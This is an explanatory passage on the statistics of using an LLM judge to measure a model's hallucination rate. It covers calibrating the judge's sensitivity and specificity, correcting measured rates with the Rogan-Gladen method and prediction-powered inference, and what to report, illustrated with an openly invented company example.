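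All of this assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates on every model. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that judges may favour replies from related models, which would distort a comparison whatever measure the tester used to choose the judge. Fine-tuning could cause a similar problem by making false statements sound more professional and so harder to catch. The company should calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for each version of its model, although each group will then contain even fewer hallucinated replies.

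### Too few hallucinations to measure sensitivity

Suppose the company checks its judge on 50 replies, people label 6 as hallucinated, and the judge catches 5 of those. Its sensitivity is 83%, but the Wilson interval for 5 in 6 runs from 44% to 97%, so the judge might miss more than half of all hallucinations or almost none. The other 44 replies can only be used to estimate specificity, but they give a much more precise estimate. If the judge wrongly flagged 2 of them, the interval would be 85% to 99%.

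Even with the 100 replies in the table, the interval for the judge's sensitivity runs from 31% to 83%. If there were 60 hallucinated replies and the judge caught 50 of them, the interval would narrow to between 72% and 91%. At a hallucination rate of 12%, finding 60 would mean labelling about 500 random replies.

The company can save labelling work by enriching the sample with replies that look suspicious. Suppose it collects 2,000 replies, and a second, unrelated judge marks 160 of them as suspicious. People then label 100 of the suspicious replies and 200 of the other 1,840. The company runs the judge it wants to check on the same 300.

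| | Suspicious | Others |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | 160 | 1,840 |
| Labelled by people | 100 | 200 |
| Hallucinated | 70 | 10 |
| Caught by the judge | 60 | 3 |

People found 80 hallucinated replies among the 300 they labelled. A random sample would have needed about 800 replies to yield as many. The judge caught 63 of the 80, or 79%, but that figure is too high because the sample overrepresents obvious cases. Each labelled reply in the suspicious group stands for 1.6 replies in the full set, and each of the others stands for 9.2. Weighting the counts accordingly gives about 204 hallucinated replies, of which the judge would catch about 124, for an estimated sensitivity of 61%.

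The weighted estimate is also fragile, because ten replies in the second group represent nearly half of all the hallucinations. If the judge had caught five of them instead of three, the estimate would have been 70%. An ordinary Wilson interval for 63 in 80 would not reflect this, so the company should calculate the interval from the weighted counts, for example by resampling within each group.

The company could also treat the replies flagged by the judge under test as the suspicious ones, and the weighting would still be valid. But every hallucination that judge misses is among the replies it did not flag, so a different signal is more useful for finding them. The company could use a second judge, as here, or look for questions that the documents don't answer. With any signal, every reply must have some chance of selection, and the company must record that chance. Agreement, precision and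 kappa need the same weighting, because otherwise they reflect a set of replies with far more hallucinations than customers would see.

### What published checks have found

Ren and colleagues tested six open-weight models as judges of hallucination, without reference documents or web search. They used 400 English conversations that people had with chat models in 2023, each with two questions and two replies, and published them with human labels as a benchmark called AuthenHallu. The labellers found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 replies, or 31.4%.

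The best model overall, Qwen-3-32B, caught 64.5% of the hallucinated replies with a precision of 63.3%. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 94 of the 549 other replies, which gives a specificity of 83% and a Youden's J of 0.47. Gemma-3-27B caught more of the hallucinated replies, 72.1%, but its specificity was only about 72%. Mistral-7B caught 27.9%. A majority vote among three or five models did not beat the best single model on any measure, which suggests that the models tended to make the same mistakes.

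The human labels account for some of this disagreement. Three people labelled the first 200 conversations, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.59 (Fleiss' kappa, which allows more than two raters). One of them labelled the other 200 alone. The labels also follow a broad definition of hallucination. One reply reaches the right price for a bat, 50 cents, through several lines of faulty algebra. It counts as a hallucination because the working contradicts itself, so a judge that checked only the answer would mislabel it. In another case, a user asked how to make an illegal drug, and the model described the drug instead. That counts as a hallucination because it conflicts with the request, although it would not under the company's own rule. The company's judge also has an easier task, since it can read the product documents.

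*Judge's Verdict* examined the related task of judging whether an answer matches a reference answer. Three people scored each of 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right, and the average kappa between pairs of people was 0.80. Han and colleagues compared 54 language models with the people and placed 27 in their top tier, with kappas close to the human figure. Newer models did not always match people more closely. Scores from Llama-3-70B, from 2024, had a correlation of 0.88 with the average human score, compared with 0.81 for scores from GPT-5's chat version.

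Han and colleagues warn that correlation with human scores is not enough to validate a judge, since a judge that always scored answers a little too low could correlate almost perfectly with people and still rarely give the same score. A drawback of their own labels for measuring hallucination is that an answer gets zero whether it contradicts the facts or fails to answer the question, so the benchmark can't be used to test whether a judge can tell a false answer from an abstention.

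Medical studies cover a wider mix of judgements. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and charted 13 that reported how often a judge agreed with experts. The rates ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Only some of these studies concern hallucination. In one of those, the judge checked 13,290 statements in summaries of hospital stays and agreed with experts on 89%. In others, agreement was 73% for rating counselling replies and 66% for matching biomedical terms. Studies that found poor agreement may have been less likely to publish a figure.

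The method of comparison can greatly change how well a judge appears to agree with human labels. In one study in the review, the judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. In another, the same set of labels gave 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59. Ten studies in the review reported kappas, which ranged from 0.59 to 0.88.

In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure, an average kappa of 0.118 between language models acting as judges. Three small models read answers to questions from simulated mental-health patients and decided whether each answer suggested managing symptoms at home, visiting a doctor, or seeking tests or a specialist. The kappa refers to these judgments about medical advice, not to hallucinations,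 which the paper also measures.

The low average comes largely from one model, a version of Llama, which labelled nearly every answer as recommending both home care and a visit. Its kappa with the other two models was close to zero, while those two had a kappa of 0.48 with each other on home care. On tests and specialists, Llama and OLMo agreed 97.6% of the time but had a kappa of 0, because both almost always chose "no". No person labelled the answers, so we can't tell from the study which model was right.

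Liu and colleagues found that the choice of judge could reverse a conclusion. With OLMo as the judge, answers recommended a visit more often when patients wrote with few details than when they wrote carefully. With Qwen judging the same answers, the result was the opposite, and both differences were statistically significant. If the company has no human labels, it can at least run a second judge to check whether its result depends on the first.

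Changing the judge matters less when the models under test differ widely. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 26 models encourage unhealthy attachment in users, which is also a different problem from hallucination. The models' violation rates ranged from 13.8% to 67.3%, and changing the judge left their ranking almost the same (rank correlation of at least 0.96). The company's two versions are much closer together, so a few changed labels could reverse their order.

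### Whether a judge may replace a person

People disagree with one another too, so no judge can match all of them perfectly. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore ask whether a judge represents a group of labellers as well as another member of the group would. Their test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Set aside one person's labels.
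2. For each item, compare the judge's label and that person's label with the labels of everyone else.
3. Calculate how often the judge matches the others at least as well as the person does, and how often the person matches them at least as well as the judge does.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled labellers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
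5. Repeat for each person and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

In its basic form, this test is risky for rare events such as hallucinations, because a judge that never flags anything can pass. Suppose three experts agree perfectly on 100 replies, 10 of them hallucinated. Such a judge matches the experts on the 90 clean replies and loses on the other 10, so its share is 90% and each expert's is 100%. The gap of 0.1 is significantly below the allowance of 0.2, and the judge passes against all three experts.

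Something similar happened in Calderon and colleagues' own data. They tested models on four ratings of summaries, including consistency, which covers whether a summary is faithful to its source. People gave the top consistency rating 89% of the time. Mistral-v3, a weak model, also gave mostly top ratings, and it scored 0.87 on the consistency test, against about 0.45 for the other models. But across all four ratings, its correlation with people was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight, and a company checking for hallucinations should use it.

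The test also requires the same people to label all the items, or at least a large share of them, which is often impractical. Some of the same researchers removed this requirement in a newer test, AltRA-Test. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, need at least three human labels per item, but the labels can come from different people each time. The procedure is:

1. Draw a random sample of items with replacement, as in a bootstrap.
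2. Draw three human labels for each item, and make a copy in which the judge's label replaces one of them.
3. Calculate the agreement in the all-human set and in the mixed set, using Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for chance much as kappa does.
4. Subtract the human agreement from the mixed agreement and add a margin, which is 10% of the human disagreement.
5. Repeat many times (300 in the main experiments). The judge passes if at least 95% of the results are above zero.

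If human agreement is 0.60, for example, the margin is 0.04, so agreement must be at least 0.56 with the judge included. The judge that never flags anything would fail. Replacing one of the three perfect experts with it would lower agreement from 1 to about 0.47, and the margin would be zero because the experts never disagree.

Omar and colleagues ran the test with 18 models on 20 labelled datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a prompt that asked for reasoning first, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. When each judge used the prompt that worked best for it, they passed in 95. The second figure is probably somewhat inflated, since trying several prompts gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. The results depended heavily on the task. Every judge passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where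 people agreed with each other almost perfectly (0.90). Most of the datasets cover matters such as irony, safety and preference, so the pass rate can't be applied to hallucination.

One dataset, of small photographs, came with correct answers to check the test against. The test passed 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones.

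The paper finds that about 100 items are often enough, but only under certain conditions. In simulations with four possible labels, judges that were better than the human labellers passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200, while worse judges passed less than 5% of the time. Tasks with only two labels, such as hallucinated or not, need more items. On the real datasets, judges that passed with 300 items typically needed about 110, but that figure excludes the judges that failed. At the company's hallucination rate, 100 replies would also contain only about 12 hallucinations, too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity well. The company needs sensitivity and specificity to adjust its reported rate for the judge's errors, and passing either test doesn't provide them.

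Both tests compare the judge with the human labellers, so careless labelling makes the tests easier to pass. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to describe the labellers and report how well they agreed. Omar and colleagues recommend using their test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because in their simulations a judge that labelled at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1.

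### Errors that people and judges share

Suppose the manual gives a two-year warranty but excludes batteries in a footnote, and the model replies that the warranty covers every part for two years. If two labellers and the judge all miss the footnote, they will agree on the wrong label. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors of this kind, and neither can kappa or Youden's J if the human labels are the standard. A better judge that noticed the footnote would score lower, because its correct label would count as a false alarm.

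A human label on a factual question, such as what a warranty covers, records what someone found when they looked it up, so the company can check the label against the manual. For questions of taste, such as whether a reply is polite, there may be nothing to consult beyond what people think.

Rechecking only the replies where the judge and the people disagree would bias the result in the judge's favour, because it would correct the people's mistakes where the judge was right but never find a mistake they both made. In the table of 100 replies, the company should recheck the 8 disputed replies and a random sample of perhaps 20 of the 92 agreed ones against the documents. Ideally, the person doing this would know the products and not have seen any of the labels.

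## Correcting a measured rate for the judge's errors

Once the company knows how often its judge misses hallucinations and raises false alarms, it can estimate the hallucination rate that people would have found. The calculation takes one line, but on a test of fifty replies the estimate has a very wide margin of error.

In this part of the invented example, the company has a new judge and a calibration set of 50 hallucinated and 50 clean replies, all in valid JSON. The judge flags 42 of the hallucinated replies and 4 of the clean ones, so its sensitivity is 84%, its specificity is 92% and its J is 0.76.

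### How far the flagged share is from the true rate

Imagine that this judge reads 1,000 replies, of which 120 are hallucinated. It flags about 101 of those 120, and also about 70 of the 880 clean replies. The flagged share is 17.1%, although the true rate is 12%. These numbers follow the formula already used to compare judges, in which *x* is the true rate and *y* the expected flagged share:

*y* = sensitivity × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*)

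| True rate | Expected flagged share | Share of flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0% | 100% |
| 2% | 9.5% | 82% |
| 6% | 12.6% | 60% |
| 12% | 17.1% | 41% |
| 50% | 46.0% | 9% |

This judge overstates the hallucination rate when fewer than a third of replies are hallucinated and understates it when more than a third are. At low rates, most of its flags are false alarms. If the company's model stopped hallucinating, the judge would still flag 8% of its replies.

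Even a very accurate judge has the same problem when the event is rare enough. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers violating content that makes up 0.1% of a platform. If a labelling model wrongly flagged one clean item in a thousand, about half of its flags would still be wrong.

### The Rogan-Gladen estimate

Solving the formula for *x* gives

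*x* = (*y* + specificity − 1) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this estimate in 1978 for medical screening tests. It subtracts the false alarms that the judge would raise if every reply were clean, then scales up the remainder. If the judge flags 9 of 50 new replies, or 18%, the company subtracts 8 percentage points and divides the remaining 10% by 0.76, which gives a corrected rate of about 13%.

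Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, but they treat a correct answer as the positive event. Their sensitivity is therefore the specificity in this example, and vice versa. Their formula takes the share of replies the judge approves, here 82%, and returns an accuracy. With the correct values, it gives (0.82 + 0.84 − 1) / 0.76, or 87% accuracy, which matches a hallucination rate of 13%. If the company forgot to swap sensitivity and specificity, it would get 97% accuracy and report a hallucination rate of 3%.

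The corrected rate is uncertain for two reasons: the fifty test replies are a sample, and so are the replies behind the judge's error rates. With *n* test replies, *h* hallucinated calibration replies and *c* clean ones, the variance is approximately

[*y*(1 − *y*)/*n* + (1 − *x*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*c* + *x*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*h*] / J²

For 9 flags in 50, the 95% margin is about 16.5 points either way. Nearly three quarters of the variance comes from the small test set. Dividing by J makes the standard error about a third larger.

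A rate can't be negative, so a range from −3% to 30% makes little sense. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted interval that adds a few imaginary replies to each count, much as Agresti-Coull does, and cuts off anything below 0% or above 100%. The adjusted interval runs from 0% to 31%. If people labelled the same fifty replies and found 6 hallucinated, the margin of error would be about 9 points, so for a test this small the company should have people read the replies instead of using the judge.

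### When the estimate is negative

If the judge flags only 3 of the 50 replies, the flagged share is 6%. This is less than the 8% it would flag on average if every reply were clean, so the formula gives a negative rate, −2.6%.

A negative estimate can easily occur by chance. If the model never hallucinated, the judge would flag three or fewer replies about 43% of the time. With a true rate of 6%, it would still do so about 11% of the time, so a negative estimate doesn't prove that the model never hallucinates. The judge's specificity may also be higher than the calibration set suggested, or the new replies may be easier to judge than the calibration replies.

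The company should report the rate as 0%, with an interval of 0% to 13%, and mention that the estimate was −2.6% before being raised to zero. It should keep the negative number for any later calculation. If it averaged the results of ten small tests after raising every negative estimate to zero, the average would be too high.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) follows a similar procedure on a much larger scale. A model judged 65,704 pairs of points from reviews of scientific papers as similar or not, and the researchers corrected the results with 164 labelled pairs. The model's false-alarm rate was 3.2%, so they set the estimate to zero when it marked a smaller share of pairs as similar. To compute the interval, they resampled whole papers and redrew the model's sensitivity and specificity each time.

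No correction can help if the judge hardly ever flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on agents that handle customer transactions, describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations, so the researchers had no signal to correct. They calculate that if such a judge reports a 10% defect rate, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, though they consider this range only a rough illustration.

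### When the correction is worth the labels

A larger test set easily reduces the first source of uncertainty, because the judge can label thousands of replies, but the error in the judge's measured sensitivity and specificity remains. With the company's 100 calibration labels and an unlimited test set, the margin would fall from 16.5 points to about 9, the same as for fifty hand labels.

Lee and colleagues reduce the margin further by choosing how many replies of each kind to label. Their procedure starts with a small pilot, such as ten correct and ten incorrect answers, to get rough error rates. It then divides the remaining labels to make the interval as short as possible. For the company's judge, it would use about 24 hallucinated and 76 clean replies instead of 50 of each, since most of the uncertainty comes from false alarms. The margin with an unlimited test set would shrink from 8.8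 to 7.4 points. The company can't know which replies are hallucinated until someone reads them, so it would have to find likely ones with another signal and weight the results.

Lee and colleagues also estimate how many labels a tester needs. In one example, a judge approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and it approves 30% of the answers in a very large test. They estimate that an interval less than 10 points wide requires about 200 calibration labels, split equally between correct and wrong answers. This example is favourable because the corrected accuracy is zero and the formula cuts off the part of the interval below zero. Even so, their published code gives a width of about 13 points for these inputs, so a tester planning a budget should run the calculation for their own judge.

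If people are going to label replies anyway, the company could simply use those labels to estimate the hallucination rate directly. With an unlimited test set and a large random calibration set, the Rogan-Gladen estimate has a smaller variance than the human labels alone only if

*x*(1 − *x*) ≥ [(1 − *x*) × specificity × (1 − specificity) + *x* × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)] / J²

At a true rate of 13%, the left side is 0.114 and the right side is 0.141 for the company's judge, so the correction is not worthwhile, however many replies the judge reads. It would be worthwhile only at true rates between about 18% and 72%. Raising the judge's specificity from 92% to 94% would make it worthwhile at 13%.

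Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous replies. None was accurate enough to improve on using human labels alone. The small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

Correcting the scores can make a ranking better or worse. When the researchers ranked six models using labels from Gemini-3-Flash, the raw scores matched the human ranking in none of 100 random splits of the data, and the corrected scores matched it in 37. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw scores matched it in 86 splits and the corrected scores in only 46, because the small calibration sets added more noise than the correction removed. With four times as many calibration labels, the corrected scores matched it in 75 splits and the raw scores in 61.

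The Rogan-Gladen estimate is most attractive when the calibration labels already exist. If the judge's error rates stay the same, a company can use one calibration set to correct every later test without labelling anything new.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen estimate uses human labels only to measure the judge's error rates. If the company labelled a random sample of replies, the share that people marked as hallucinated is already an estimate of the rate, but the formula doesn't use it. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from that share and uses the judge to improve it.

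Suppose the company draws 2,100 replies at random and people label 100 of them, finding 12 hallucinated. The judge flags 17 of the same 100 replies, and 360 of the other 2,000, or 18%. These figures are invented too. The judge's rate is one point higher on the large set than on the small one, which suggests that the 100 replies happened to contain slightly too few hallucinations. PPI adds the difference to the human figure:

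12% + (18% − 17%) = 13%

An inaccurate judge can make this estimate worse than the human labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore multiply the difference by a weight, λ:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the labelled set)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The best weight is the covariance between the human and judge labels, divided by the product of the variance of the judge's labels and 1 + *n*/*N*, where *n* is the number of labelled replies and *N* the number of unlabelled ones. Here the best weight is a little over 0.5, which gives an estimate of about 12.5%. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives 13.3% from the same data.

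When a judge's labels carry no information, the covariance and the weight are both zero. This is why Angelopoulos and colleagues can prove that, in large samples, their method is never less precise than using human labels alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that PPI remains valid even when the pattern of the judge's errors is unknown, because it never treats the judge's labels as true.

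Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods. They proved that with a random calibration set and many labels, PPI++ has the lowest variance, followed by PPI and then Rogan-Gladen. Their formulas give these margins for the company's judge at a true rate of 13%, with 100 random hand labels and an unlimited test set:

| Method | 95% margin |
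|---|---|
| PPI++ | ±4.9 points |
| PPI | ±5.8 points |
| Hand labels alone | ±6.6 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±7.4 points |

With PPI++, the 100 labels give about as much precision as 180 labels would alone. The gap between methods is larger for weak judges. Chen and colleagues tested two judges on three sets of Chatbot Arena votes, with human labels for a tenth of each set (fewer than 50 votes). The judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen. Intervals based on the raw judge labels were narrower, but for half of the judge-dataset combinations they never contained the true value in 1,000 random splits.

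The gain from PPI++ depends on the squared correlation between human and judge labels. Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if this value is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The company's judge scores 0.45 at a hallucination rate of 13%. At a rate of 2%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it would score only 0.13, because most of its flags would be false alarms. The judge would therefore become less useful for measuring hallucinations as the company's model becomes more reliable.

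All these comparisons are for large samples. With few labels, the estimated weight is unreliable, and Arawjo's software does not report any statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. That minimum is low for hallucination, since 15 random replies at a 12% rate would contain about two hallucinated ones.

### What has to stay the same

PPI and PPI++ assume that the labelled and unlabelled replies come from the same population. The company's original calibration set, in which people marked 50 replies as hallucinated and 50 as clean, does not meet that condition. The judge flagged 46% of that set. If it flagged 18% of a large test set, ordinary PPI would estimate a hallucination rate of 50% + (18% − 46%) = 22%, compared with 13% from Rogan-Gladen.

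The Rogan-Gladen estimate allows the hallucination rate to differ between the test and calibration sets, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation that held test accuracy at 50% and varied calibration accuracy from 25% to 75%. Their method stayed unbiased, while PPI did not. Chen and colleagues, who favour PPI++, leave such shifts to future work.

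The choice of correction depends on how the company picked the replies to label. If it drew them at random from the test, PPI++ makes better use of them and remains valid even if the judge makes more errors on some kinds of reply than on others. If the company deliberately collected hallucinated replies, or is reusing labels from an earlier test with a different hallucination rate, it needs Rogan-Gladen or a weighted version of PPI. Hand-picked or reused labels can still mislead if they cover a different mix of replies, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity on them may not match those on the test.

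### Sharing one calibration set between two models

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when a tester calibrates a judge on one model's replies and applies that calibration to another model. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice MMLU-Pro questions. The judge saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct one. The answer key provided the true labels. For the shared correction, Fiedler used a third of the questions as a calibration set, with true labels for Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were an existing model and Gemma a new one without labels.

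On the biology questions, Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, or +0.048. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these estimates:

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

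The judge approved 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so its raw labels already favoured the wrong model. Correcting both models with the same error rates could not fix this, because the specificity cancels out of the comparison and the corrected difference is just the raw difference divided by J. Dividing by a J of 0.38 kept the wrong sign and made the error much larger. The interval also looked convincing because it reflected sampling error but not the mistaken assumption that the error rates were equal.

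Separate calibration with Rogan-Gladen removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction, by labelling both models' answers to half as many questions. It got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size, and its interval missed the true value. All the methods used one random split of the questions, so an unlucky calibration set may partly explain this.

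Fiedler recommends calculating J separately for each model and checking whether the difference, ΔJ, is close to zero. In biology ΔJ was −0.289, with an interval that clearly excluded zero, so the check would have given a warning. In mathematics the check would have missed the problem because the interval for ΔJ included zero. The models were practically tied there (+0.003), yet the shared correction gave −0.089, with an interval entirely below zero.

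### Why fine-tuning may change the judge's errors

A calibration set labeled for the original model may not suit the fine-tuned version, even if the two seem closely related, because fine-tuning often changes the features that influence judges. Li and Liu's fine-tuned model, for example, wrote more professional summaries but invented far more sums of money. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) notes that judges tend to prefer longer and more elaborate text, and argues that testers should use a few trusted labels to check any assumption about such a bias for each judge and task.

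Return to the company's judge, calibrated on the original model, and suppose fine-tuning doubles the true hallucination rate from 6% to 12%. The shared correction gives the right answer for the original model. For the fine-tuned one, it depends on whether the judge's errors changed:

| Sensitivity and specificity on fine-tuned replies | Flagged share | Corrected with the original error rates |
|---|---|---|
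| 84% and 92% (no change) | 17.1% | 12.0% |
| 60% and 92% (false statements harder to spot) | 14.2% | 8.2% |
| 84% and 98% (fewer false alarms) | 11.8% | 5.1% |

In the last row, the company would report that hallucination fell from 6% to 5% when the true rate had doubled. A tidier writing style that made the judge less likely to flag clean replies would be enough to cause this.

Fiedler derives a formula for the bias. Adapted to hallucination, the error in the fine-tuned model's corrected rate is

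[*x* × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − *x*) × (change in specificity)] / J

where J is the original value. At a 12% rate, a change in specificity has more than seven times the effect of an equal change in sensitivity. The formula also exposes a weakness in relying on ΔJ. If sensitivity fell by 6 points and specificity rose by 6, J would not change at all, but the corrected rate would be almost 8 points too low. The company should compare sensitivity and specificity individually.

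Significance tests on raw judge labels have the same flaw. If fine-tuning left the true rate unchanged but raised the judge's specificity from 92% to 98%, the flagged share would drop by more than 5 points, and the drop would be highly significant in a test with thousands of items. Arawjo therefore advises researchers never to run tests directly on judge scores, even when the judge agrees well with people. In his simulations of numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was often highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

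With fifty items, people can label all 100 replies from the two versions, and the company doesn't need a judge. For a larger test, it can have people label both versions' replies to a random sample of the questions and apply PPI to the change in the rate between versions. Suppose human labels on 200 questions show a rise of 5 points, while the judge finds a rise of 4 points on those questions and 3 points on 5,000 others. Ordinary PPI gives 5 + (3 − 4) = 4 points. To get an interval, the company can resample whole questions within each set, so that the two replies to a question stay together.

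### What to report

Fiedler ends with a checklist for anyone publishing results from a judge. Adapted to hallucination rates and extended with the points above, it asks for:

- the number of replies the judge read and the number it flagged, for each version of the model
- whether the published rate is raw or corrected, the method of correction, and whether "positive" means hallucinated or correct
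- the number of hallucinated and clean replies in the calibration set, how the company chose them, and which version wrote them
- sensitivity, specificity and J for each version, with the counts behind them and their intervals
- for a comparison that shares calibration, the change in sensitivity and in specificity between versions, with intervals
- the corrected rate or change with its interval, what sources of uncertainty the interval covers, and the original estimate if it was below zero

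If J is low or the judge's errors differ between versions, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of searching for the method with the most favourable result.

For one version of the invented model, the entry could read: "The judge flagged 9 of 50 replies (18%). When tested on other replies from the same version, it flagged 42 of 50 hallucinated replies and 4 of 50 clean ones. The Rogan-Gladen estimate of the hallucination rate is 13%, with a 95% interval of 0% to 31% that accounts for sampling error in both the measured replies and the test replies."
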